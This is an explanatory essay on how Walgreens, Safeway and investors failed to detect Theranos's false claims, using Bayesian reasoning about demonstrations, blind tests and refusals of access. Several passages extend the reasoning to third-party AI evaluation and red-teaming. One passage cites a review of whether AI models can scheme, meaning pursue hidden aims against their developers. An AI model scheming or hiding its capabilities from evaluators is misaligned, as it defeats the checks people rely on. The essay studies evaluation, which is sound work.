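# Why expert due diligence failed on false technology claims, and what that means for AI evaluation

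## What due diligence can establish when the seller controls the evidence

Due diligence means checking a company's claims before investing in it, buying from it or partnering with it. Investigators read accounts and contracts, call past customers and interview managers. If the company sells a technology, they also try to find out whether it works, but the company holds most of the evidence. It owns the product, employs the people who understand it and usually decides what visitors see. Hiring experts does not remove this difficulty. Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose machines could not do what it claimed, signed contracts with companies whose experts had looked into it.

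### Who checks, and how

The best-documented due diligence routine is that of venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Geslevich Packin, 2025) describes the steps. The investor reads a business plan and interviews the founders. If both sides want to go on, they sign a term sheet, a provisional agreement on the deal. The lead investor then sends a list of requests, and the company responds by putting documents in an online folder called a "data room". Follow-up questions and meetings with management come next, and outside professionals often do much of this later work. The paper cites a survey of nearly 900 venture investors in which the average deal took 118 hours of work and ten calls to references over 83 days.

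Investors put a fair amount of effort into due diligence, but the company chooses the documents that answer their questions. A call to a reference the company did not name is one of the few steps outside its control. Investors also do less checking when money is plentiful. In the boom of the early 2020s, they cut back or dropped their reference calls, and the share of deals in which they required a formal legal opinion fell from about three-quarters to about half in three years.

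Corporate partners and acquirers make similar checks before they sign. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, directors must inform themselves before a major decision, but courts presume that they did and hold them liable only for gross negligence. Regulators can have legal power, but they often got it late. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the United States made approval of new medicines compulsory only after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Even regulators with legal power may lack independent evidence. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

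An auditor can check a company's accounts against outside sources. An auditor who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, and one who doubts a sale can ask the customer. Accounting standards also define what each figure must mean. Fraud is still possible, as Enron and Wirecard showed, but the auditor doesn't have to rely on the company alone. A claim that a machine can run a certain test often can't be confirmed with an outside source. Somebody has to run the machine on suitable inputs and know what the right output would be.

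Due diligence takes specialists who are willing to go back to basics. *Seven principles of successful technology due diligence*, published by CDP, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, describes an examination of a product that regulators had approved and other companies already used. Everyone assured CDP's team that the technology was sound and that only mass production was difficult. The team examined the central component anyway and found a flaw serious enough for the client to halt the acquisition.

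Third-party evaluators now do comparable work on AI. They test a developer's models or check its safety claims, for instance by measuring how far a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access provides all the internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in roughly this way, and counts the ability to retrain the model as white-box access. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and settings of a deployed system, with none of the model's internals, so the term is unclear without a list of what the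 evaluator could see.

AI evaluators depend on the developers they check, much as investors depend on founders. A founder with several offers can turn away an investor who asks awkward questions, and a developer can refuse to give an evaluator access. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access any customer has, and that they relied on developers' goodwill for anything more and sometimes for funding. In 2026 a few became embedded evaluators, with staff working inside a developer.

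### What a demonstration is worth

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with an investor considering a new share offering. The firm's officers present accounts checked by an outside auditor, an earnings forecast reviewed by their bankers, and an impressive demonstration of the firm's new technology. Nobody can check the forecast until time has passed. The demonstration feels like the most direct evidence because the investor sees the technology work.

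In a demonstration, the seller chooses the task, the setting and what the observer sees. The truck maker Nikola, for example, published film of a truck that seemed to be driving under its own power but was rolling downhill. A blind test removes the most important of these choices, because the checker supplies the problems and hides the correct answers from the seller and the operator until the results are on record. For a blood analyser, the problems could be samples that another laboratory has already measured.

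How far either should change an investor's mind is a matter of arithmetic, once the investor has put numbers on a few judgements. The rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the posterior odds only through this ratio. A spectacular event that would have happened whether or not the claim was true has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

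Suppose, for illustration, that an investor gives a start-up's claim a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, a demonstration will succeed 95% of the time, because even working machines sometimes break down. If it is false, a demonstration will still succeed 80% of the time, because the seller can usually choose a task the machine can manage, or can help it along. A blind test makes both harder to do, so a false claim passes only 5% of the time, while a true one passes 90% of the time.

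| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Probability if claim true | Probability if claim false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration succeeds | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Demonstration fails | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Blind test passed | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Blind test failed | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 3% |

The successful demonstration multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 1.19, which gives 0.30, or a probability of about 23%. An investor who has watched the product work should therefore be only slightly more confident in it than before. A passed blind test multiplies the same odds by 18, which raises the probability to about 82%. The blind test is stronger evidence because false claims seldom pass it, as the third column shows. Working products pass it slightly less often than they get through the demonstration. The table also shows that a failed demonstration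 would be quite informative, and sellers rehearse because they know this.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output. If their method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attempt leaves the odds unchanged.

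A short run of successes is also poor evidence about rare failures, even when nobody has staged anything. Kaur, who works at a security firm, considers a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts. If the question is whether its rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

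An investor unimpressed by one demonstration may ask for more. If ten demonstrations were independent, ten successes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 5.6, raising belief from 20% to 58%. This calculation requires that, if the claim is false, one success doesn't make the next more likely. That is hard to believe with a single seller, because whatever made a false product succeed in the first demonstration (an easy task, a hidden substitute, a person doing the work out of sight) is still there for the second.

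In the extreme case, eight out of ten sellers with a false claim have a trick that never fails. If the claim is false, the probability of ten successes is then 80%, the same as for one. A genuine machine that works 95% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The unbroken run therefore counts against the claim, and belief in it falls to about 16%. Real tricks do sometimes fail, so nobody should treat a perfect record as proof of fraud, but the tenth showing on the seller's terms adds almost no evidence. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a second piece of evidence adds weight in proportion to how surprising or different it is, given the first. A checker with time for one more test should change the task or the operator rather than watch the same demonstration again.

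Endorsements can fail in the same way. Aran and Geslevich Packin describe "proxy due diligence", in which an investor trusts a company because other reputable parties have backed it and does no checks of its own. If five investors each relied on the other four, their backing counts as one piece of evidence at most. Some backers of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, did pay for checks. The fund Tiger Global, for example, hired the consultancy Bain before investing $38 million. But Aran and Geslevich Packin write that FTX's investors mostly examined its technology and market and overlooked the risk of fraud.

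The arithmetic depends on numbers that somebody has to estimate. Outside reviewers faced this problem when they examined an argument by Google DeepMind that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) contains no likelihood ratios in its main text, on the grounds that the estimates would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who tried estimating them found that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence in a structured way, but they had no direct use for the results. The table above seems useful for the same reason. The 80% is a guess, but having to write down a figure makes a checker consider how often a false product would pass.

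### What a refusal of access shows

Sellers often refuse when checkers ask for a better test. Economists have argued that buyers should treat such a refusal as strong evidence against the product. If proof is easy to provide, the firm with the best product will offer it. Buyers then assume that the silent firms are worse, so the second-best firm offers proof too, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that this "unraveling" requires buyers to hold correct beliefs about silence. In the published version of their laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown unless they got repeated feedback. Investors get very little such feedback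 when they learn the truth about a start-up only years later.

The argument also requires that honest firms can prove their claims with little risk or effort, and in technology they often can't. CDP accepts that a leaked trade secret can seriously harm a company. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with grey-box access to an AI developer's model might reconstruct details of its design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up staff time.

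Suppose, again only for illustration, that 80% of firms with a true claim refuse deep access and 95% of firms with a false one do. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or 0.84, so a refusal lowers the checker's belief that the claim is true only slightly, from 20% to about 17%. Consent would be much stronger evidence. Only 5% of firms with false claims grant access, compared with 20% of firms with true claims, so consent would raise that belief from 20% to 50% before any testing.

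A checker can make refusals more informative by removing the honest reasons for them. A blind test on the buyer's own samples exposes no trade secrets because the machine stays closed. For AI models, Charnock and colleagues propose interfaces that allow some analysis of the internals without handing over the model, together with on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and confidentiality agreements. If terms like these reduced refusals among honest firms to 10%, while 90% of the others still refused, a refusal would cut belief in the claim to about 3%, as low as a failed blind test would. It is uncertain whether they would reduce honest refusals that far, since an honest start-up may be short of staff or have another interested investor who asks for less.

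### Lack of skill and lack of access

An expert can miss a false claim because they don't know what to look for or because they never get access to it. CDP warns about the first problem, which hiring the right specialist would remedy. Generalists may not realise that they need to dig deeper, whereas a pathologist could have questioned whether a few drops of blood were enough for all the tests that Theranos advertised.

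That remedy does not help an expert whom the company keeps away from the machine. Kaur's precise version of this limit for AI benchmarks is that no rescoring or regrouping of the results can increase the most they can prove once the test and its budget are fixed. Likewise, a skilled reader will learn more from a data room than a novice, but only up to a limit set by what the company put there. Lack of skill and lack of access can look identical afterwards, because in both cases an expert examined the product and the deal went ahead. Asking whether the expert requested the decisive test helps tell them apart. In a third case, the expert requests the test and reports the refusal, but the client signs anyway.

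### False claims and optimistic forecasts

None of these methods can settle a forecast. A blind test can show whether a device runs 200 tests on a drop of blood today, but not whether it will do so within two years. A founder may get that prediction badly wrong without deceiving anybody. Aran and Geslevich Packin draw a related distinction between innovation risk, the unavoidable chance that a new idea fails, and fraud risk, which comes from deliberate deception. When a seller states a forecast in the present tense, an investor who is used to hearing ambitious plans may mistake the false statement for another plan.

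Venture investors have reasons not to examine a founder's claims too closely. About 6% of their investments bring in 60% or more of their returns, so missing a great company costs them more than backing a bad one, and a founder who feels interrogated can take the deal elsewhere. An investor who stands to make twenty times the stake may sensibly back a claim with a 23% chance of being true. Customers and employees who take that investment as a sign that somebody has checked the product face the same risk that the claim is false, but have no prospect of a twentyfold return.

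## Theranos and the companies that considered using its tests

Walgreens, an American chain of more than 8,000 pharmacies, began selling Theranos's blood tests in September 2013. Its customers could reasonably assume that a company of that size had made sure the tests worked. Walgreens had spent three years looking into Theranos, with help from the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine and two laboratory consultants. The supermarket chain Safeway had made its own enquiries, but both companies signed contracts without finding out how little Theranos's machine could do.

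Most of the evidence comes from court cases. Executives from both chains testified at the trial of Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos's founder and chief executive, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors. Customers also sued Walgreens, which settled before a jury could decide how much it had known. The two sides disagree in their court filings about several of the events below, and no court has resolved those disputes.

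### The claims and the machines

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip instead of tubes drawn from a vein. By 2009 the company had almost run out of money, and in early 2010 she offered its service to Walgreens and Safeway. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, later sued, and its *Complaint* (2018) alleges that she told Walgreens that Theranos's analyser could perform about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory could, in less than an hour and for much less than competitors charged. Holmes also approved presentations that said testing could begin in Walgreens stores by the last quarter of 2010.

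Theranos had two main types of machine. The older one, the Edison, handled one sample at a time. It could run only immunochemistry tests, which use antibodies to detect a substance such as a hormone. The newer miniLab was supposed to run other kinds of test as well. The SEC alleges that the miniLab was not ready in 2010, and that Theranos never used it to test patients before closing its laboratories in 2016.

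After the launch, Theranos offered more than 200 tests. According to the SEC, the Edison ran 12 of them at most. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that its engineers had altered to accept fingertip samples. It ran the remaining hundred or more on standard laboratory equipment or sent them to other laboratories. Adam Rosendorff, who directed Theranos's laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014, gave the same number for the Edison when he testified at Holmes's trial, according to the government's brief opposing her appeal (United States, 2023).

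Theranos's own machine ran about 6% of the types of test the company offered. An accurate result could easily have come from another company's analyser, so satisfied customers were poor evidence that the machine worked.

### Reports with drug companies' logos

Theranos had tried to sell its technology to drug companies before it approached shops. According to trial testimony cited by the US government, Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. Schering-Plough was dissatisfied with the report it received and found Holmes "cagey". Celgene decided to keep using established methods.

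In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens three documents, which she described as "independent due diligence reports" from Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline, based on the companies' own technical validation. Theranos had written them. According to the US government, Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the companies' logos herself and had strengthened the conclusions shortly before sending the reports.

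Someone with relevant experience did read the reports. Walgreens' *Motion for Summary Judgment as to All Class Claims* (2023), which asked the court to reject its customers' claims without a trial, says that Sharon Glave Frazee, a vice-president who had worked for a large laboratory company, concluded from the reports that Theranos appeared to offer scientifically valid testing. According to Mashayekhi's *What we've learned so far from the trial of Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes* (2021), Wade Miquelon, then Walgreens' chief financial officer, testified that the research had impressed the company and that it had missed a misspelling of Schering-Plough's name.

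Frazee had the expertise to judge whether the results in the reports were good, but not to tell who had written them. She could have found out by phoning Pfizer. According to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the customers' reply to Walgreens, consultants urged Walgreens to speak to the companies that had supposedly validated the technology. Walgreens's account of its checks includes no such call. This was perhaps the easiest check available to anyone, and it did not require Theranos's permission. Holmes was still sending the reports to investors in 2014.

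### The Johns Hopkins review

Walgreens also engaged a team of five from Johns Hopkins, including the directors of two of its laboratories. In April 2010 they met Theranos for about four hours and looked at data it supplied. In a two-page report, they called the technology "novel and sound", listed accuracy among its special strengths and said they had identified no major weaknesses. The report included a disclaimer that it did not endorse any product.

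The Johns Hopkins reviewers had not tested the machine. According to evidence at Holmes's trial, Johns Hopkins had relied on Theranos's information and had never validated "the box". Accounts differ over whether the reviewers saw it. Walgreens says that Theranos demonstrated its technology to them, but the customers' lawyer told a court in 2023 that they had not seen it in person, Courthouse News reported.

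At least one reviewer seems to have asked for the right test. California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight* quotes a 2016 *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which people familiar with the matter said a Johns Hopkins scientist told Holmes at a meeting that his researchers needed the device in their own laboratory. Holmes agreed to provide one. *Walgreens Reportedly Struck Theranos Deal Without Verifying the Tech* (Mukherjee, 2016), which summarizes the same investigation, reports that Theranos never delivered it. The newspaper dated the meeting to spring 2011, a year later than the court filings do, so there may have been two meetings.

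Mukherjee also relays the newspaper's claim that Theranos did give a device directly to Walgreens, but with unusual blood tests that were hard to compare with anyone else's. If so, Walgreens had the device but couldn't learn much from it, because Theranos had chosen the tests.

The Johns Hopkins team had the skill to assess the technology but did not have the machine, and its report should have said so in the same sentence as "novel and sound". A reader at Walgreens who wanted the deal could quote those three words and leave out the disclaimer. The report also mentioned that Johns Hopkins had itself been talking to Theranos for two years about using the technology. Walgreens later cited these talks in its defence. They may have been a sign of confidence, but they also gave Johns Hopkins a reason to stay on good terms with the company its own reviewers were assessing.

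### What Walgreens's consultant asked to see

In 2010, Walgreens hired Kevin Hunter, who ran a laboratory consultancy called Colaborate, to help it assess Theranos. In a report that June, he recommended "in-depth diligence" on the science and on whether Theranos could expand its service, with realistic expectations. The customers' filing lists four things he proposed. The table's last column is an assessment of what each might have exposed.

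| Hunter's proposal | What happened, according to the customers | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Have a reputable laboratory run parallel tests | Walgreens never arranged it | Inaccurate results |
| Place a Walgreens project director in Theranos's office | Walgreens never did so | Daily problems with the machines |
| Tour the laboratory as well as the offices | Theranos said this was "never going to happen" | Which machines the laboratory used |
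| Open the device | Walgreens forbade it | Which kinds of test it had the parts to run |

Theranos refused only one of these proposals outright. Walgreens turned down another and did not pursue the other two. According to the customers, Walgreens executives then asked Hunter to stay away from meetings because his questions were slowing the deal.

Theranos told Walgreens that no more than 25 tests were ready but that it could develop hundreds more within weeks. Hunter said this was impossible. An executive who shared his concerns reportedly answered that Walgreens had to assume the technology was going to be real, and that "with our help they can get there". Miquelon testified that he had understood that comprehensive testing on a tiny sample was "theoretical" at first and that Theranos expected to achieve it over time. Because these executives treated Theranos's claim as a forecast, they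 saw the missing proof as a normal delay.

Walgreens was also in a hurry. In their filing, the customers quote its chief financial officer's aim to "move extremely fast" and say Walgreens worried that its rival CVS would reach Theranos first. Theranos dodged questions when Walgreens's staff asked for ordinary financial information, but Walgreens signed its first contract on 30 July 2010. The contract gave it exclusive rights to future tests, and the customers say it also agreed to buy $30 million of testing components in advance. Walgreens says it made no payments under this contract and had not committed to a launch.

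Walgreens gives a different account of Hunter. It quotes him as being excited about a possible "game changer" and saying after a visit in August 2010 that everyone had "walked away feeling good". Several Walgreens employees testified that he never told them the technology did not work. His memo after the visit did warn that Theranos might be overstating its scientific progress, but Walgreens points out that the warning appeared in a section on computer systems. Walgreens also says its staff visited Theranos's headquarters and laboratory in the first half of 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Theranos refused to let anyone see the laboratory.

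Hunter's June report shows that he wanted deeper checks. The claim that he clearly warned his clients rests largely on a deposition he gave in 2022, after Theranos had been exposed as a fraud. In it, he said he wished he had said more but "couldn't find the words". He left the project in November 2011 and tried to rejoin it in 2014. It seems most likely that he asked good questions but softened his conclusions, as a consultant hoping for more work might. His clients could then read his reports as support.

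### The certificate and the second contract

The 2010 plan was to put Theranos's machines in Walgreens stores. This raised the question of approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, and in June 2011 Walgreens postponed the launch. Under a second contract, signed in June 2012, staff would instead collect blood in the stores and send it to a Theranos laboratory. This avoided the problem for the time being, because the laboratory needed only a certificate under CLIA, the federal rules for medical laboratories. Walgreens bought a $40 million convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, and agreed to pay a $100 million "innovation fee" in instalments.

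The customers say that Walgreens did no further technical or financial checks before signing and received no financial statements. Walgreens says it was entitled to rely on the laboratory's certificate. Inspectors had visited the laboratory. The rules also require proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples without knowing the correct values.

Proficiency testing hides the correct answers from a laboratory, but it does not stop the laboratory from using a different machine from the one in question. The reports of Theranos's proficiency tests recorded that it had used commercial analysers, so its results were evidence only that those analysers worked, which nobody doubted.

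The customers and Walgreens dispute whether Walgreens saw this warning. The customers say in their filing that Theranos gave two executives reports naming the commercial equipment in June 2012. Walgreens says the evidence is one internal Theranos email, in which Holmes asked a colleague to print only one of several attachments, and that attachment did not name the equipment. None of Walgreens' witnesses remembered seeing the other attachments.

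In October 2012 Walgreens sent another consultant, Paul Rust, to review Theranos's test data for a day. Rust had been an executive at Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest American laboratory companies, and he knew what the review lacked. He testified that laboratories often break the rules of proficiency testing, and that a meaningful review would have included visiting the laboratory and talking to the scientists. The summaries he received left out which machines had produced the results, and he reported "excellent performance". Walgreens later cited this finding in its defence. Rust could have stated in the report what he had not been able to check, but Walgreens had asked him only to read the data he received and write about it.

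The customers allege that in January 2013 Walgreens also gave up some of its contractual rights to investigate Theranos. The next month its chief financial officer wrote, "We need a profit rocket now."

### The executives' blood and the room of miniLabs

By the summer of 2013, the miniLab still could not test patients' blood. The SEC alleges that in July, Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, Theranos's president, asked engineers to start modifying commercial analysers so that the launch could go ahead.

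That July and August, Walgreens executives had their own blood tested at Theranos. According to the SEC, Holmes told employees to put Edisons and miniLabs in the room where Theranos took the fingertip samples. Staff then ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines without telling the visitors. Testimony at Holmes's trial supports the main point, that the executives thought the device in front of them was testing their blood. Walgreens also says, citing evidence from the criminal cases, that Theranos used a "demo app" to hide failures and corrected or removed results it considered questionable before sending them out.

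The executives could have checked the results by sending a second sample to an ordinary laboratory, but this might not have revealed the deception, since a commercial analyser can produce a correct result. Somebody from Walgreens needed to follow a sample from the finger to the machine that analysed it.

Holmes also led a group of executives on a tour. The SEC alleges that she had told employees to fill a room in the clinical laboratory with miniLabs, although Theranos could use them only for research. The visitors saw rows of machines and understood that these would test their samples. Hunter had asked to see the laboratory to find out what was in it, but his former clients saw a room that Theranos had arranged for their visit.

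People inside Theranos knew the service was not ready. According to trial testimony, the company had validated no tests for patients on any version of its device by the launch date, and several scientists resigned because they did not want unreliable machines used on real people. Holmes told them she had promised to deliver to the customer. Walgreens had added to the pressure by making its next payment depend on the launch, which gave Theranos a reason to open on time with whatever machines it had. If the payment had depended on passing an independent test, Theranos would have had a reason to allow one.

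The first store opened in September 2013, and at the end of the year Walgreens paid $75 million of the innovation fee early. The SEC alleges that Walgreens would not have done so if it had known that commercial analysers were running most of the tests.

Walgreens staff could soon see for themselves how many customers still needed blood taken from a vein. Theranos had promised to bring the share below 10%, but it never fell below 40%. In November 2013 Theranos said that the technology was "almost there". Walgreens accepted this as a delay, and by August 2014 it had cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200. When nurses in the stores' clinics asked for proof that the finger-prick tests were accurate, Walgreens gave them comparison data from Theranos that a senior Walgreens doctor had reviewed and thought good. Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016, eight months after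 a newspaper investigation reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines.

### Safeway

Holmes gave Steven Burd, then chief executive of Safeway, much the same sales pitch. She told him that Theranos had shrunk the conventional laboratory into a small device, and that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had validated it. Burd testified that Safeway spent at least 100 hours on due diligence before it signed in September 2010. That is close to the average for a venture investment.

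Burd knew about the most important gap, which was that Johns Hopkins had not validated the machine. He testified that experts there had told him they had not been able to keep it long enough to do so, according to Axios' *Theranos trial reveals investors' questionable due diligence*. That explanation differs from the report that the machine never arrived.

One reason Burd went ahead anyway seems to have been Holmes's claims about Theranos's finances. In mid-2010 she said that the company was "cash-flow neutral", meaning that it took in as much as it spent, and that she expected revenue of $223 million in 2011 and $934 million in 2013. Burd testified that he took the cash-flow statement to mean that Theranos already had considerable revenue, Courthouse News reported. If that had been true, other customers were presumably paying for the machine because it worked, so the claim took the place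 of the missing test. Theranos's actual revenue was about $500,000 in 2011 and nothing in the next two years. An accountant with no knowledge of blood testing could have checked the cash-flow claim against bank statements.

Holmes's charm and knowledge of the subject also won Burd over. He grew frustrated as the delays mounted, but Safeway had set no firm deadlines for the launch because, he explained, the technology was so new. Without a deadline, there was no point at which Theranos had clearly failed. Safeway spent more than $350 million on the project and renovated nearly 1,000 stores for a service that never opened in them, according to Mashayekhi. That spending may have made it harder for Safeway to abandon the project.

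The SEC alleges that Safeway's chief lawyer asked about a rumour that Theranos was having trouble with its analysers. Holmes and Balwani assured him that there was no technological problem and that the machine could perform 90% of the tests doctors usually ordered. The partnership was already fading by mid-2013 because Theranos could not deliver the single small device it had promised.

### Whether the companies should have asked for more

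At the trial, Holmes's lawyers argued that Walgreens and Safeway were sophisticated companies with large legal teams, and that she had been open with them about a speculative venture. They got Miquelon to agree that Walgreens had known the Edison was unfinished and that FDA approval might be an obstacle. Both contracts also allowed the retailers to withdraw. The defence could also point to Miquelon's continuing support for Holmes, since he wrote to her in 2015 telling her to "hang in there".

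Prosecutors replied by having the executives describe how Holmes had misled them. The government said Walgreens believed, because of Holmes's assurances, that Theranos's own machines would run the vast majority of the tests. This seems a good answer to Miquelon's concession that the product was unfinished, since an executive can know that without knowing that another company's analysers are running the tests. When Judge Edward Davila sentenced Balwani, whom a separate jury had convicted of fraud, he found that Walgreens had not known that Theranos used other companies' machines for most of its testing.

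The defence was right that both companies could have asked for more. Holmes's lies explain much of what Walgreens believed, but Walgreens could still have called Pfizer or refused to sign until Johns Hopkins had the machine. The lies are a better excuse where the companies did ask questions. Safeway's lawyer asked Holmes the right question directly, and the answer he allegedly received was false.

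In May 2023 Judge David Campbell ruled that the customers suing Walgreens had enough evidence for a jury to find that the company had been recklessly indifferent to the truth or had deliberately ignored it. He also ruled out punitive damages because the evidence would not support a finding that Walgreens actually knew of the fraud and intended it, according to G2 Intelligence's *Labs in Court* (2023). The customers' lawyers later acknowledged that the judge had called some of Walgreens's arguments "potent", including that Theranos had defrauded it too, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Walgreens agreed to settle within weeks of the ruling. The court approved a $44 million settlement fund in February 2024, according to Keller Rohrback, a law firm that represented the customers.

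## Theranos's investors and board

Theranos urgently needed money when it opened in Walgreens stores. In November 2013 it had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. Holmes and Balwani used the Walgreens launch to attract investors. Over its lifetime the company raised $945 million, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial exposes investors' carelessness in dealing with Holmes*. Much of the money came from people who had made or inherited fortunes in other businesses.

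PFM, a San Francisco hedge fund with a team of health-care specialists, examined Theranos for two months before it and its affiliates invested $96.1 million in 2014. The DeVos family office, which manages a fortune from the direct-selling company Amway, did far less checking and invested $100 million the same year. A jury later found that Holmes had defrauded both investors.

### PFM's questions

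Brian Grossman, PFM's managing partner, was an experienced biotechnology investor. The Almanac (2021) reported from Holmes's trial that he put three analysts on the deal and that the team spoke to industry, regulatory and medical experts. PFM met Holmes and Balwani in December 2013, and later alleged in a lawsuit that the two had claimed to have tests covering at least 1,000 of the standard codes for laboratory work, enough for 99.9% of all orders.

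*Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos* (Parloff, 2016) reports PFM's account of how Theranos also explained its ten years of secrecy: PFM said it was told that the company wanted to wait until it could offer every test its competitors did. That explanation made the Walgreens launch look like proof that the work was finished.

In January 2014 Grossman's team sent Theranos two pages of questions. He testified that they asked some of them in several forms so that there would be "no ambiguity, no confusion" about what the machine could do, and that they were told it had no limitations. The same two people answered every version, so the rewording helped catch misunderstandings but did little to catch a lie.

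PFM toured the laboratory and the factory where Theranos made its analysers. Holmes showed the fund a miniLab and said Theranos was using it to test patients, which it never did. Grossman also interviewed a Stanford professor, Channing Robertson, but Robertson had helped Holmes start the company. Holmes also said Theranos had earned more than $200 million from the military and drug companies. The real total was about $10 million, according to the government's appeal brief (United States).

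Grossman also asked to speak to Walgreens and to United Healthcare, an insurer whose interest in Theranos had impressed him. Balwani refused the United Healthcare request and discouraged him from calling Walgreens because it "wouldn't look good" for investors to ask questions, according to The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. A call could have been very useful, because Walgreens was counting how many customers still needed a needle in the arm.

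Grossman's best check was a blood test he took at a Walgreens store without telling Theranos. The staff drew blood from a vein, and the results took longer than the four hours that Theranos advertised. According to The Almanac, Balwani attributed the use of a needle to a rare test that Grossman's doctor had requested, and the delay to trouble with a single test in the laboratory. He and Holmes also falsely assured Grossman that Theranos's own device had analysed his blood.

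PFM understood that only 1% or 2% of tests still required blood from a vein. At 2% per test, a patient whose doctor ordered five tests would have about a 10% chance of needing a vein draw. In 2014, the actual share of Walgreens customers who needed one never fell below 40%. By this rough estimate, a vein draw was about four times as likely if Theranos was overstating its technology as if it was telling the truth, so his should have worried him. PFM could have sent its three analysts to other stores the same week, and three more vein draws would have been hard to blame on unusual test orders.

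PFM's analysts had doubts. One wrote that it "sounds sci-fi to me" that Theranos had done so much in secret. Shortly before the deal closed, an analyst reported that many of the tests would not qualify for FDA approval, that the FDA might order Theranos to stop, and that PFM already knew some tests could not be accurate when miniaturised. That last point contradicted the assurance that the machine had no limitations. PFM seems to have treated the contradiction as one more risk in a promising technology, but it was also a reason to distrust the people answering its questions.

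Holmes's lawyer asked Grossman why PFM had invested even though Theranos had denied it access to Walgreens and United Healthcare. Grossman replied that he had to rely on Theranos for all his information, Courthouse News reported. His answer explains why PFM did not learn more, but not why it invested after its checks had turned up a vein draw, a late result, two blocked enquiries and a contradiction. PFM could have withheld its money until Balwani agreed to the call to Walgreens.

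### What the DeVos office accepted

Holmes courted rich families because larger investment firms might have pressed her to take Theranos public, according to Lisa Peterson, who helped manage the DeVos fortune. Peterson testified that Holmes had provided thick binders of documents, private conversations, a long tour in Palo Alto and an on-site blood test, Bloomberg reported.

Peterson did not visit a Theranos centre in a Walgreens store, call anyone at Walgreens or hire an outside expert. She was afraid that Holmes would drop the family from the deal if she investigated further. "We were very careful not to circumvent things and upset Elizabeth," she testified.

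| Check | PFM ($96.1 million) | DeVos office ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Consulted several | Hired none |
| Visit to Theranos | Toured the laboratory and factory | Toured the company and had a blood test there |
| Blood test in a Walgreens store | Grossman had one unannounced | None |
| Conversation with Walgreens | Asked for one, but Balwani discouraged it | Did not call, for fear of losing the deal |
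| What it accepted instead | Answers from Holmes and Balwani | Answers from Holmes and a report with Pfizer's logo |

Peterson relied heavily on the report to which Holmes had added Pfizer's logo. Holmes's lawyer pointed out that Theranos's address and website appeared at the bottom of every page, but Peterson said she had not recognised the address. She had also believed that machines inside the Walgreens stores were running the tests. The lawyer suggested she could have learned from Theranos's website that the company's laboratory ran them, according to The Almanac.

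At a meeting in October 2014, Theranos told the DeVos party that it had revenue of $140 million and was breaking even. Its actual revenue for all of 2014 was about $150,000. Theranos forecast revenue of $990 million for 2015, which Holmes supported by saying that 900 Walgreens stores and 300 Safeway stores would open. Walgreens had cut its own target to 200 stores two months earlier, so a phone call to Walgreens would have undermined the forecast. The family had been considering an investment of $50 million but doubled it after the meeting. Peterson wrote to Holmes that her boss had "committed on the spot".

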